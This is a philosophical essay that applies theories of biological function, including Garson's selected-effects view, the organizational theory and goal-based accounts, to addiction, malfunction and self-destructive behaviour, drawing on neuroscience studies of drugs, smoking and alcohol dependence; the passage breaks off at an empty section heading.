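In the 1960s Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel closed one eye of newborn kittens for several months. Most neurons in the kittens' visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye, and they still did not respond to the other eye after it was open again. When both eyes stayed closed, many neurons could still respond to both, so disuse alone does not explain the loss. The connections from the two eyes apparently compete, and those from the open eye displace the others.

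In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson argues that the winning connections gain a new function, carrying visual signals to the rest of the brain. The traditional selected-effects theory does not explain this as easily, because it assigns functions to things that reproduce or get copied, whereas connections between neurons only last for a longer or shorter time. Garson therefore drops the copying requirement and defines a part's function as whatever effect caused it to reproduce more than its rivals or to outlast them.

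Garson's main argument is that the reasons for accepting the traditional theory also support his own. Philosophers accept the traditional theory because a history of selection separates functions from side effects, explains why a part exists and allows a part to have a function it fails to perform. A history of outlasting rivals does the same for a connection in the kitten's brain. The connection both carries signals and uses energy, but it is there because it carries signals, and that would still be its function if an injury later stopped it from doing so. Garson concludes that it is arbitrary to reserve functions for things that reproduce.

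Critics reply that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet hardness is not a rock's function. Garson first answered that the rocks, unlike members of a population, do not affect one another's survival. His critics then imagined rocks in a tumbler, where the hard ones grind down the soft. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, now requires that members of a population affect one another through their use of a shared resource. Rocks in a tumbler don't use up a shared resource, but connections to the same neuron may well do so, since they seem to compete for a limited supply of the chemicals that sustain them.

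### From kittens to drugs

In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau (2019) extend the idea to learning from reward. They imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One connection in its brain makes it eat when it sees red, and another when it sees blue. Only the red things bring a reward, so the brain keeps the connection for red and loses the one for blue. The surviving connection now has the function of making the rat eat when it sees red, even if no earlier rat ever encountered such food.

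Garson and Papineau suggest that in real brains, dopamine selects connections by strengthening those that led to an unexpected reward. Drugs release dopamine without providing a benefit such as food, so they strengthen the connections that led to taking them. Garson and Papineau call this a "rogue" selection mechanism. They think the connections it favours, and the behaviour those connections produce, have the function of leading the person to the drug they took, such as alcohol or cocaine.

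Under Garson's theory, however, experience can strengthen a connection without giving it a function. Panic attacks strengthen connections, but Garson denies that this gives panic a new function, because the connections don't compete with others. For drug-taking to have a function, the connections behind it must have outcompeted others.

The evidence that some connections in the brain strengthen at the expense of others is incomplete. In 2018 Vincent Pascoli and colleagues let mice press a lever that switched on their own dopamine neurons, and some of the mice kept pressing even when it also gave them electric shocks. In those mice, the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, to part of the striatum had become stronger. Weakening these connections made the mice less persistent, and strengthening them in mice that had given up made those mice start pressing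 again. This is excellent evidence that learning had changed particular connections and that the change drove the behaviour, but it does not show that other connections weakened as a result.

Competition is easier to find among behaviours than among neural connections. An animal pressing a lever cannot groom or look for food at the same time, so a habit that takes up more of its day leaves less time for others. Garson already accepts that trial and error gives behaviour new functions. His example is a baby that learns to cry more piercingly because piercing cries bring its father. By that standard, there is a good case that the heroin user's routine of finding and injecting the drug has a function, whether or not his neural connections competed.

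### Fagerberg's objection

Garson used this result against the view, which Wakefield holds, that every disorder involves a failed function. Addiction is a disorder, Garson argued, but if learning has given the addicted brain the function of seeking drugs, then addiction is functional and not dysfunctional. Harriet Fagerberg replies that it could be both. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. According to the generalized theory, if learning has selected part of the brain for producing addictive drug use, then producing it is that part's function.
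2. No single connection could produce anything so complicated. The part in question must be a large system that includes the orbitofrontal cortex.
3. The orbitofrontal cortex also has an evolved function in making decisions, which includes checking impulses.
4. It contributes to addiction precisely by making decisions and checking impulses badly.
5. So the same effect of the same tissue is both a function, because of learning, and a malfunction, because of evolution.

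A part can perform one function and fail at another without contradiction. A male fiddler crab's enlarged claw, for example, evolved for both display and fighting, and a claw may look impressive but have a weak grip. But the claw's appearance and its grip are different effects. Fagerberg objects that under the generalized theory, a single effect counts as both functional and a malfunction, in the same sense of "function".

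Fagerberg compares this with foot-binding in nineteenth-century China. Bound feet looked dainty, as people intended, and were bad for walking for the same reason. We don't find this contradictory, because a purpose that people impose on a foot differs in kind from the function it evolved to perform. Fagerberg thinks we should likewise treat learned and evolved functions as different in kind. Garson's parity argument assumes there is no good reason to separate them, and the conflict between them gives her one. She adds that an artefact's function can also explain its features, and that the artefact can fail to perform it, yet Garson himself does not think one theory should cover both artefacts and organisms.

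### What the orbitofrontal cortex does

Many researchers now think the orbitofrontal cortex mainly helps an animal work out what its actions will lead to. The claim that it checks impulses rests largely on the behaviour of people and animals with damage to it. But in 2013 Peter Rudebeck and colleagues reported that monkeys could still adjust when a choice stopped being rewarded if the damage destroyed only the region's neurons and spared the nerve fibres passing through it. Earlier operations had cut those fibres too, which may explain why the animals had seemed unable to stop making a choice that was no longer rewarded.

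Fagerberg could revise her third step accordingly, and there is good evidence that drugs can impair this other ability. Federica Lucantonio and colleagues trained rats to take either cocaine or sugar and tested them weeks later. The rats that had taken cocaine were worse at using what they knew to predict the outcome of a new combination of cues. Artificially activating their orbitofrontal neurons restored the ability. The researchers decided which rats got cocaine, so the difference was not there beforehand.

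The weak step is the fourth, the claim that the cortex contributes to addiction by doing its evolved job badly, so that the contribution and the failure are the same thing. In Pascoli's mice, the cortex contributed by driving the lever-pressing through stronger connections. The poor predictions of Lucantonio's rats might be a separate effect of cocaine that no reward selected. If so, addiction is like the crab's claw after all, because the brain has learned to produce one effect and fails to produce another.

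But Fagerberg's objection does not depend on addiction, and the immune system is a clearer example. When an antibody binds to a foreign particle, the cells that produce it multiply, and Garson counts this as selection that gives the antibody a new function. In diseases such as lupus, the body selects antibodies in the same way for binding to its own tissues. The same binding is then the antibody's function by Garson's theory and a failure by the standard of what antibodies evolved to do.

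### Two histories, two standards

Garson accepts that such conflicts occur. A theory of how people form beliefs can allow someone to hold two contradictory beliefs, and he sees no reason why a theory of functions shouldn't allow a similar conflict. He says the brain's reward system might have the evolved function of pursuing food and sex and the learned function of pursuing cocaine instead.

He also argues that the traditional theory has the same problem, because evolution can select for opposite things at different levels. Among water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds, selection may favour sexually aggressive males within a group but work against groups that contain many of them. This example is less persuasive than the one about antibodies. If selection among groups just works against aggression, aggression harms groups but isn't a malfunction. Functions would conflict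 only if selection among groups had given the males a trait whose function was restraint.

I think his first reply needs to specify each time which history the standard comes from. There is then no contradiction in saying that an antibody is doing what the body selected it for but failing at what antibodies evolved for. But this addition concedes much of what Fagerberg wants, since she denied only that the functions learning creates are of the same sort as the heart's. It also undermines Garson's case against Wakefield. If a condition can be functional by one standard and a malfunction by another, showing that addiction has a learned function doesn't settle whether something that evolved has failed.

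Fagerberg also describes the reverse conflict, in which a surgeon cures a man's addiction by disabling exactly the connections that produced it. By the evolved standard, his brain is now working well. On Garson's account, the connections are malfunctioning, because they can no longer do what learning selected them for. A few strokes have had similar results. In 2007, Nasir Naqvi and colleagues studied smokers who had quit after brain damage. Of the 13 whose damage included the insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body, 12 had quit at once, easily and without further urges, compared with four of the 19 with damage elsewhere.

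A malfunction need not be bad for anyone. Such a smoker can therefore now have a malfunction in the connections that made her smoke, even though that sounds perverse and few people would want to keep the function of producing cigarette cravings.

### Millikan and the housecat

Millikan also gives functions to learned behaviour, but in her theory the behaviour and the learning mechanism that produced it have different functions. If an animal repeats a behaviour because it brought a reward, the behaviour's function is to get that reward. If the animal copies another animal's behaviour, the function is to produce the effect it saw that behaviour have. The learning mechanism has the further function of producing the kind of behaviour that helped the animal's ancestors.

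Cofnas illustrates the difference with a housecat that learns to shake its owner's hand for a treat. The handshake's function is to get the treat, and it succeeds. But Cofnas thinks the cat's learning mechanism evolved to connect hunger with hunting, and here it gets the cat fed without making that connection. This may describe the mechanism too narrowly. Ancestral cats presumably also benefited from learning where to scavenge, so the function could be to connect hunger with whatever has brought food before. In that case the mechanism is performing its function. The choice of description matters less for a drug user, because heroin, unlike the handshake, brings none of the things that learning evolved to get.

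Millikan can also explain how a brain connection gets a new function even though the connection doesn't reproduce. Some mechanisms have the function of making something that fits the circumstances, as a chameleon's skin makes a colour to match its background. If the chameleon sits on a shade of green that none of its ancestors encountered, its new colour has the function of hiding it against that green. Millikan calls this a derived function, because it comes from the function of the mechanism that made the colour. A learned connection can get a derived function in the same way.

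Garson and Papineau agree that this account usually gives the same answers as their own theory, but think drugs are an exception. Learning evolved to produce behaviour that brings real benefits, so drug-seeking cannot derive the function of getting drugs from it. Yet they find it natural to say that drug-seeking has that function, and conclude that selection within a life must be able to create functions on its own. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that learning hijacked by a drug still produces behaviour with derived functions. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the derived function might be to get something like food or safety, which drug-seeking always fails to do. People who reject learned functions may also not find it natural to say that drug-seeking is for getting drugs.

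### A cigarette after meals

If only evolution creates functions, a woman's twenty-year habit of lighting a cigarette after every meal has no function. It is a by-product of a learning mechanism that is probably working normally.

Fagerberg could add that the habit has a learned function, but would look for a malfunction somewhere other than the habit itself. If the woman can sit through a ten-hour flight without smoking and makes sensible decisions about money and work, the habit alone is poor evidence that any part of her brain has stopped doing what it evolved to do. The two standards may not conflict in her case.

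On Garson's theory, the neural connections that make a smoker reach for a cigarette after a meal have the function of making her do so, if they prevailed over competing connections. On Millikan's theory, the function of lighting up is to get the reward that established the habit, presumably the effect of nicotine. If she started smoking by copying her friends, her first cigarettes may have had another function, such as making her look grown-up.

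These answers give different results if someone secretly fills the packet with nicotine-free cigarettes. When she lights one after dinner as usual, the connections have performed their function, which was to make her light it, but the lighting has failed to perform its function because it delivers no nicotine.

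## What the organizational theory says about self-destructive behaviour

According to the organizational theory, a part's function is what it now does for the body that maintains it, whereas theories that appeal to selection or learning base function on the part's past. If a man has injected heroin for ten years and it is wrecking his body, the organizational theory implies that no part of him has the function of making him inject. That is probably right, but other cases are harder, because some self-destructive behaviour keeps a person alive for the day and some keeps other people alive.

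### Flows, constraints and closure

A hot drink left on a table cools to room temperature and then stops changing, a state physicists call equilibrium. A living body stays far from equilibrium only by constantly taking in energy and matter to replace what decays. A candle flame does something similar, since its heat vaporizes the wax and draws in the oxygen the flame needs.

Unlike a flame, a body has many parts that direct these flows. In *Biological Organization*, Bich calls such parts constraints. A constraint channels a process and stays the same while the process lasts. A pipe, for example, can carry water from a pond across hills to a tank that the water would hardly ever reach by itself, and the flow doesn't use up the pipe. Arteries channel blood in much the same way, and enzymes channel chemical reactions by holding molecules in positions where they can react.

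Over longer periods constraints wear out, and the body has to rebuild them using other constraints. In a mammal, the gut takes up glucose, the blood vessels distribute it, and enzymes in the cells release its energy. The cells then use that energy to renew the gut, the vessels and the enzymes. This mutual dependence is called closure, although the body still needs food and air from outside to survive.

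Mossio and colleagues use closure to define function. In their definition, a trait has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. The trait contributes to maintaining the organization of a system.
2. That organization helps to produce and maintain the trait.
3. The system makes distinct parts, which contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

Oxygen and food meet the first condition but not the second, because the body doesn't make them. Mossio and colleagues therefore call them useful, not functional. By the same reasoning, heroin and whisky could at best be useful. Only the drug-taking, or the parts of the brain that produce it, could have a function.

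A trait can have a function without being essential to life. People can live without sight, but someone who loses it has to find other ways of getting food and moving about. Mossio and colleagues call each way of staying alive a regime of self-maintenance. Every human regime depends on a heart that pumps. Eyes have a function because a sighted person's regime depends on them, even though some other regimes do not.

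### Failures the body cannot make up for

Saborido and Moreno (2015), in *Biological pathology from an organizational perspective*, explain malfunction through the way a body regulates itself. When an animal senses danger, its heart speeds up, its liver releases glucose and its digestion slows. Each organ has to work over a range of rates, and the other organs rely on it to do so. A trait malfunctions when four things are true:

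1. The rest of the organism relies on the trait to produce some effect within a certain range.
2. The trait cannot produce the effect within that range.
3. The body's regulating systems react to the failure.
4. Their reaction does not fully make up for it.

A failing heart still pumps, but it can't supply blood as fast as the other organs need it. The body reacts, for instance by limiting movement, but the animal still can't run or hunt as it could before. If the heart kept pumping normally but stopped making a sound, no other organ would have to adjust, so the heart would not have malfunctioned.

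The fourth condition matters most when harm is slow. The valve between the heart and the aorta normally has an opening of 3–4 cm². In some older people it thickens and narrows, but blood flow stays nearly normal until the opening shrinks to less than a third of its usual size. Even then, the heart muscle can thicken and keep up the flow for years. Saborido and Moreno hold that the valve malfunctions only when this compensation starts to fail. A doctor who found the narrowed valve early would probably say something was already wrong with it.

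Saborido and Moreno's account has an advantage over the view, associated with Christopher Boorse, that a part is diseased if it works less well than is typical for the person's age and sex. On Boorse's view, someone has to decide how far below typical is too far. Saborido and Moreno draw the line where the body can no longer compensate, a point doctors can look for in a single patient without knowing about other people or human evolution.

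### Ten years of heroin

The argument that heroin use has no function has two premises:

1. A part of a person has the function of producing a behaviour only if the behaviour contributes to maintaining the organization that maintains the part.
2. On balance, continued heroin use undermines the user's organization.

On the organizational theory, then, no part of the user has the function of producing continued heroin use. Garson and Papineau conclude that the brain connections responsible do have this function, because their theory requires only that learning selected them.

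The second premise is a medical claim, and it is hard to deny for the man who has injected heroin for ten years. He has had repeated infections, and any dose could stop his breathing. But heroin also does him some good, because it ends the vomiting and sleeplessness of withdrawal so that he can eat and rest. The three conditions do not specify whether a contribution has to outweigh the damage that comes with it. If it didn't have to, almost any behaviour would have a function, so the premise needs the words "on balance". Heroin does him more harm than good because withdrawal, though miserable, soon passes and rarely kills.

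A behaviour with no function may be a by-product, like the noise of the heart, rather than a sign of malfunction. To find a malfunction, one has to find a part that can't perform its function.

The control of breathing is one possible example of malfunction. Nerve cells in the brainstem normally speed up breathing when carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. Opioids make these cells respond less, which is how an overdose kills. But naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, can restore breathing within minutes, so the cells are still sound. Saborido and Moreno are inconsistent about such cases. They allow external conditions to cause the failure, which would mean that a blindfolded man's eyes are malfunctioning. But they also trace malfunction to the part's own structure, which would exclude both the blindfold and the overdose. The second, stricter version seems better, because under the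 first, anything external that stopped a part from working would count as causing a malfunction.

An overdose also exposes a problem with the third condition, which requires the body's regulating systems to react. If the drug has disabled the regulating system, there may be no reaction, but a failure that severe is still a malfunction. The condition should require only that the body would react if its regulating systems were working.

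For addiction, the more important candidate is whatever regulates the man's choices. His other organs depend on him to switch between activities as his needs change, so that he eats when he is short of food and rests when he is ill. If he goes out to buy heroin while an abscess spreads up his arm, this switching isn't happening. He has reacted by trying to stop, but this hasn't made up for the problem. Three of the four conditions therefore seem to hold.

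The remaining question is whether an addicted person can't switch away from the drug or just doesn't. At least some of the stimulant users in Nancy Petry's trial could switch when they were offered prizes, but the trial doesn't show whether the others could have. And if heroin makes the brain overestimate what the next dose is worth, the mechanism that compares the options may still be working properly, but with a wrong estimate.

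Researchers could investigate this by watching how such a man behaves after several months in a clinic without heroin. If he ate when he was hungry and rested when he was ill, his ability to regulate his choices would seem intact. That would settle the matter under the selected-effects theory, where the question is whether a mechanism could work in the conditions it evolved for. The organizational theory would leave it partly open, because Mossio and colleagues hold that self-maintenance is always relative to an environment. The same brain might regulate his life well enough in the clinic but not in a town where heroin is on sale. On this theory, some of the soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam may have had a malfunction there that ended when they flew home.

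### Drink, cigarettes and coffee

The verdict on a behaviour can change with the system it is supposed to maintain and the period one considers:

| Behaviour | System | Period | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injecting heroin | The user | Years | No function |
| Drinking, when physically dependent | The drinker | A day, with no treatment available | Has a function |
| Drinking, when physically dependent | The drinker | Ten years | No function |
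| Smoking | The smoker | A day or a lifetime | No function |
| Drinking coffee | The coffee drinker | Days or years | A minor function at most |
| Stinging a mammal | The bee | Minutes | No function |
| Stinging a mammal | The colony | A season or more | Has a function |
| Breastfeeding | The mother | Months | No function |
| Breastfeeding | The mother and child | A generation | Has a function |

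The physically dependent drinker is the hardest case for the theory. Alcohol reduces brain activity, partly by strengthening the effect of GABA. In someone who drinks heavily for years, the nerve cells adapt by becoming more excitable. If he suddenly stops, alcohol no longer counteracts this excitability, and he may have seizures or delirium tremens, a state of confusion and agitation that can be fatal. A drink today may therefore keep him alive. His body has moved to a regime of self-maintenance that depends on alcohol. Over a single day, his drinking meets all three conditions for having a function, but over ten years it may destroy his liver and so fail the first.

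These verdicts don't contradict each other, because they concern different periods. But the verdict for a single day holds only if his alternative is to stop abruptly at home. In hospital, doctors can replace the alcohol with benzodiazepines, sedatives that also strengthen the effect of GABA, and reduce the dose over several days. Compared with that treatment, today's drink only harms him. So the theory also has to specify what would happen if the person didn't behave this way.

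The difficulty with smoking is deciding how long a period to consider. Richard Doll and colleagues followed male British doctors for fifty years and found that smokers died about ten years younger than men who had never smoked. Those who stopped at 30 avoided nearly all of that loss. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, suggest that the right period depends on the function. It has to be long enough for a body part's effect to help maintain that part. This takes very little time for the lungs, because people can't stop breathing for long, and days for the stomach.

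That sets a minimum period but not a maximum. If a few days were enough, the damage done by smoking would never count. But smoking fails the first condition even over a day, whatever damage it does later, because the smoker's body would maintain itself at least as well without the cigarette that relieves his craving. The period matters more for deciding when something in the smoker malfunctions. Lungs have a lot of spare capacity, so a smoker may lose much of it before he becomes breathless. If malfunction begins only when the body can no longer compensate, as Saborido and Moreno hold, he may smoke for thirty years before his lungs malfunction.

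Coffee shows that dependence alone does not undermine a person. People who drink it every day often get headaches for several days if they stop, but these are not dangerous. For a nurse who needs coffee to stay awake on night shifts, drinking it may help maintain the way of life that feeds and houses her. Mossio and colleagues would probably call this a secondary function, one that exists only in a more complex regime. For a retired man who drinks decaffeinated coffee out of habit, it probably has no function, but nothing is wrong with him.

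### Dying for the colony

A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually can't pull her barbed sting out of its skin. She tears herself away, leaving part of her abdomen behind, and dies. Stinging doesn't help the bee maintain herself, but it has a function if the system is the colony. The colony raised her, her sting helps to protect its young and its food, and it will go on to raise more workers with stings.

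Human cells do something similar. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, cites an estimate that about 10 billion of an adult's cells destroy themselves every day. An enzyme called caspase-3 releases another enzyme, which cuts up the cell's DNA. This process shapes an embryo's fingers by removing the cells between them, and it removes infected or damaged cells that might harm the body. Biologists say that caspase-3 has a function, but that function can't be to maintain the cell that made it, because caspase-3 destroys that cell.

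Holt finds three problems with the obvious reply that caspase-3 helps to maintain the whole body. First, one enzyme in one cell is too small to act as a constraint on a whole body. Second, the enzyme is destroyed along with the cell, so its effect does not help to maintain the enzyme. Third, if caspase-3 serves the body, it is unclear why a cell's membrane should serve only the cell.

Holt recommends a definition proposed by the philosopher Craig Delancey in 2006, on which a part can have a function because it helps to maintain itself or because it helps to bring about other parts of the same type. When caspase-3 kills a cell that would have become a fatal tumour, it allows the body to keep making caspase-3 elsewhere. The definition could also cover the bee's sting, but it brings the organizational theory closer to its rival, because a part can now have a function because of what it does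 for other parts of its type.

Delancey was thinking of reproduction, where neither the father nor the child alone meets both of the first two conditions, because a man's sperm do not maintain him and the child they help to produce did not make them. Saborido and colleagues think the original definition can handle this case. We count a person at eight and at forty as one organization, even though the body has changed greatly in size and structure and much of its matter is new, because each stage passed its organization on to the next through a continuous material link. Reproduction involves such a link too, since part of the parent becomes part of the child. Parent and child can therefore be two stages of one longer-lasting organization, which sperm help to maintain.

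If so, parenthood can have a function even when it damages the parent's health. For example, a breastfeeding mother loses some of the calcium in her bones and regains most of it after weaning. The loss and the effort of breastfeeding help to maintain the organization that she and her child share, although they don't maintain the mother herself.

This solution doesn't cover every case. A worker bee usually leaves no offspring, so the material link would have to go through the colony. An adoptive father who ruins his health by working nights has no such link to his child, although he may do just what a biological father would do for the child.

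Saborido and colleagues say that the choice between the individual and the longer organization depends on what one wants to explain, and compare it to zooming in or out. One could also zoom out from the man who uses heroin to the drug trade, where his purchases help keep his dealer in business and the dealer's heroin keeps him injecting. If stinging has a function in the colony, then perhaps injecting has one in the drug trade. But the colony made the whole bee, including her sting, while the drug trade has only altered a man who already existed. A stricter second condition, requiring the larger system to have made the part, would exclude the drug trade but not the colony.

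### Garson's panic attacks

In 2017 Garson objected that the organizational theory gives functions to things that plainly have none. His example was panic disorder. A frightened person's heart races, the racing heart frightens them more, and the fear of another attack makes one more likely. If this self-sustaining pattern has closure, then the theory implies that panic has a function.

Bich replies that Garson confuses closure with a cycle. In a cycle, each event leads to the next, as evaporation leads to rain. Closure also requires the system to produce the structures that channel those events. Panic may lead to more panic, but it doesn't produce the heart or the brain that makes it possible.

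That answer works well for panic, but drug use is a harder case because it does change the structures that produce it. Pascoli's mice had developed stronger brain connections that drove their lever-pressing. But those connections also depend on the heart, lungs and liver, which the lever-pressing did nothing to maintain. For the same reason, Saborido and colleagues deny that a tumour has a function. A tumour promotes its own growth, so theories that define function by a part's ability to reproduce itself may have to grant it one. The organizational theory avoids this because it defines function by what a part does for the whole body. It also denies a function to a craving that lasts because it leaves the person unable to end it, unless the habit counts as a self-maintaining system in its own right.

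Garson's complaint is stronger against accidental benefits. Mossio and colleagues say it doesn't matter how often a contribution occurs. They also allow that a heart's noise may have a secondary function where doctors use it in diagnosis, and that a nose may have one in holding up glasses. Suppose the heroin user goes to a clinic for clean needles, and a nurse there notices an infection that would have killed him. His injecting has contributed to his survival on that occasion. A theory that gives injecting a function for this reason is too permissive. Requiring a regular contribution would exclude the lucky visit, but it would still allow noses the function of holding up glasses.

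### Where the standard comes from

Artiga (2011), in *Re-Organizing Organizational Accounts of Function*, raises a different objection, that the theory is incomplete and can be completed only by giving up its main idea. One gap is that the three conditions specify when a trait has a function but not which function it has. Artiga easily fills this gap by requiring the trait to contribute to the system through a particular effect, such as pumping blood.

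The problem of malfunction is more serious. Mossio and colleagues describe a malfunctioning trait as one that meets the second and third conditions but not the first. But a trait has to meet the first condition to have a function at all. A heart that has stopped pumping would therefore have no function, so it could not be failing to perform one.

Artiga thinks the organizational theory's best reply is that a heart has its function because it belongs to a type of organ that pumps blood. This leaves open what makes it true that hearts as a type pump blood. It can't be that most of them do, because the function of sperm is to fertilize eggs, and most sperm never do. If the answer is that past hearts pumped blood and were selected for it, the organizational theory has become the selected-effects theory.

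Saborido and Moreno's later account offers another solution. The standard for a heart can come from the other organs in the same body, which need blood at a certain rate whether or not the heart supplies it. This standard doesn't depend on other people's hearts or on evolution.

The dependent drinker is a problem for that reply. His nerve cells have adapted to alcohol and now rely on a steady supply, so he fails by their standard when he stops drinking and by his liver's standard when he continues. One might choose between these standards by giving priority to the body's more basic regime. Artiga objects that nobody has explained how to tell which regime is more basic, except perhaps by asking which evolved first, and that would bring evolutionary history back into the theory.

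We can choose between the needs of the drinker's nerve cells and those of his liver without appealing to evolution. The liver's needs come first because his nerve cells can, with proper treatment, adapt again to life without alcohol, whereas he can't live without a working liver. This method is less helpful with parts that people can live without. A man born blind may have organized his life around touch and hearing, so that nothing else in his body relies on his eyes. We can say that his eyes are malfunctioning only by comparing him with other people or with his ancestors.

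## Can an end that harms its owner be its owner's goal?

A drinker's liver and his nerve cells need different things from him, and he may want something different again. Whatever the parts of his brain are for, the man who has injected heroin for ten years seems to have a goal of his own, which is to get heroin. That is awkward for anyone who explains goals by functions. Each of these claims looks reasonable by itself:

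1. A living thing's goals derive from the functions of its parts and its behaviour.
2. Functions serve survival or reproduction.
3. Getting heroin is this man's goal.

Getting heroin serves neither his survival nor his reproduction, so at least one of the claims must be false.

The first claim is attractive because it explains how a living thing can have a goal and fail to reach it. Barandiaran and Rama point out that if a goal were just the state a system ends up in, the main goal of every living thing would be to die. The second claim fits most organs under both the selected-effects theory and the organizational theory. The third claim is based on how the man behaves.

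### How he starts and stops

Barandiaran and Rama test for a goal by looking at how behaviour begins, adjusts and ends. Someone who finds a 50-euro note in the street bends down in order to pick it up, but she was not walking there in order to find it. For picking it up to count as her goal, she has to correct for disturbances while she acts. She should stop and do something else when she succeeds, and try another way or give up when she fails.

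The heroin user easily passes this test. He goes looking for heroin because he is running low, finds a way around obstacles, and stops looking for several hours once he has injected.

Other compulsions are harder to describe as the pursuit of a goal. Barandiaran and Rama doubt that something is a person's goal, in the ordinary sense, if the person carries on after reaching it, like someone who checks a locked door again and again. A gambler who puts winnings straight back into the machine is not simply trying to win money. The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll interviewed heavy players in Las Vegas, and some told her that they played in order to keep playing, which makes winning only a means to more time at the machine.

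López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) warn in *A Matter of Time* that persistence is too weak a test of agency, because flames and thermostats also keep themselves in a steady state. They reserve "agency" for systems that act in light of possible futures. A man who buys heroin today to use tomorrow also meets that standard.

### Relief as the real goal

A supporter of the selected-effects theory can reject the third claim. On this view, the man's real goal is an old one, such as food, safety or relief from pain, and something in his brain wrongly represents heroin as a way to reach it.

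Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that such errors are possible because goal-directed processes start and stop in response to markers, which are signs that the body needs something or has got it. Blood platelets, for instance, respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that the blood reliably meets when a vessel is injured. They cannot detect the wound itself, so the process can go wrong, and a clot may form where it blocks an artery. Heroin could cause a similar error. The body releases its own opioids to dull pain, and heroin acts on the same receptors when there is no injury.

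The man can be mistaken even though he knows exactly what he is injecting, because knowledge doesn't always correct a mechanism. People who have measured the two lines in an optical illusion and found them equal still see one as longer.

Some evidence suggests that many people engage in harmful behaviour to get relief. Kopetz and Orehek argue that self-defeating acts are means to people's goals, and that people turn to them when the relevant goal becomes active, despite the likely damage. When Matthew Nock and Mitchell Prinstein asked adolescents in a psychiatric hospital why they injured themselves, about half said they did it to stop bad feelings. People can be wrong about their own motives, so it helps to look at what they will accept in place of the harmful behaviour.

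If heroin is only a means, another means to the same end should be able to replace it. In a Canadian trial that Eugenia Oviedo-Joekes and colleagues reported in 2009, long-term users whom earlier treatment had not helped received either oral methadone or injected prescription heroin. After a year, 54% of the methadone group and 88% of the heroin group were still in treatment. Methadone prevents withdrawal, so these people probably wanted more than to avoid withdrawal. But a few others received injections of another opioid, hydromorphone, without knowing it, and most could not tell it from heroin. They seem to have wanted the effect of an injected opioid, and heroin was one way to get it.

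Selection still did not favour anyone for seeking that effect. The selected-effects theorist has to add that the effect imitates something older, and candidates are too easy to find. Rats that choose company over heroin might do so because heroin imitates company, or just because they like company more.

In any case, a means can also be a goal. Barandiaran and Rama describe a party guest who looks for ginger ale in the fridge, the pantry and a shop before finding some in a café. Finding ginger ale is her goal even if she wants it only to feel at home among her friends. In the same way, relief and heroin can both be the man's goals, so the third claim still holds.

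### Goals that come from reward

Someone who accepts that heroin is the man's goal can still hold that goals derive from functions if they give up the second claim. Learning during the man's lifetime may create functions unrelated to survival, and those functions may then determine his goals.

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave an early version of this idea. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates it with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Dretske counts the bird's pecking as an action if three things are true:

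1. Some state of the bird's visual system goes with the presence of red pellets.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes with red pellets.

Butlin thinks these conditions are too easy to meet, since even a program that learns to label photographs would satisfy them. He adds that the learning must also be sensitive to what an act makes possible later.

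Suppose that the man has to raise money, find a dealer and inject, and that only the injection brings a reward, of 1. If he corrects the value of each step by half of its reward prediction error, and all the values start at 0, they change like this:

| Times through the sequence | Raising money | Finding a dealer | Injecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
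| 10 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A learner that considered only immediate results would never learn to raise money for heroin. Raising money gains value because it lets the user go to a dealer and buy the drug. Butlin holds that an animal has goals when it has learned or worked out what to do in a way that takes account of how one step leads to another.

This also separates goals from functions. The heart has a function but no goals. According to Butlin, a part or a disposition gains a function when learning keeps it for its effects, while goals belong to the whole animal because the whole animal carries out the sequence of steps. Butlin relies on the philosopher Nicholas Shea for the claim that learning creates functions. Like Garson, Shea compares learning with natural selection, and he adds that both allow organisms to bring about the same result in varied conditions. The cracked laboratory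 hose also lasts because of its effects, but it can't bring about the same result in varied conditions.

Butlin's theory explains well how a goal can be harmful, since the learning process works the same way whether or not a reward is good for the learner. It is less clear that the theory makes heroin a heroin user's goal. Strictly, it implies that learning selects acts for their contribution to reward over time. If reward is a signal in the brain, then that signal is the user's goal, and it is equally the goal of someone baking bread. Garson and Papineau's view that drug-seeking is for getting the drug is closer to how people normally talk.

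Butlin also says this is only one sense of "goal". It does not require having anything in mind, so it can apply when a smoker lights a cigarette without thinking. The man's wish to give up heroin is a goal in the more ordinary sense. He has never abstained for long, so experience could not have rewarded that wish, but he can imagine what abstinence would bring.

### Goals before functions

In *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, Maley and Piccinini reverse the first claim by deriving functions from goals. They define a part's function as its stable contribution to the goals of organisms. The main goals are survival and inclusive fitness, a measure of reproductive success that also counts help given to relatives. These are objective goals, which an organism has whether or not it wants anything. Creatures with sufficiently complex minds can also have subjective goals. In a later chapter,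 *Functional Mechanisms*, Piccinini lists the biological goals as survival, development, reproduction and helping, and classifies any other goal an organism pursues as nonbiological.

On this account, getting heroin can be one of the man's nonbiological goals. But if it is, anything that regularly helps him get it also has a function, including his memory for dealers' phone numbers. The same brain can then have functions that work against each other.

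Piccinini's *Teleological Functions* discusses a difficult case, which Piccinini credits to the philosopher Elselijn Kingma. A stomach full of food may stop digesting because its owner is exercising hard or because a poison has paralysed it. It contributes equally little to the owner's goals in both cases, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. Piccinini explains the difference by arguing that exercise diverts blood to the muscles, whose work is more urgent at that moment, while the poisoned stomach has stopped without any such trade-off.

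Now suppose the man misses a meal because he is out looking for heroin. If urgency depends on what he wants most, this is a reasonable trade-off, like the runner's idle stomach, but if it depends on survival, something has gone wrong. Piccinini needs a ranking of goals to decide between these answers, and a list that includes anything an organism pursues doesn't rank them. The account also doesn't explain how a creature comes to have a nonbiological goal, but Butlin's theory does.

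### Habits that keep themselves going

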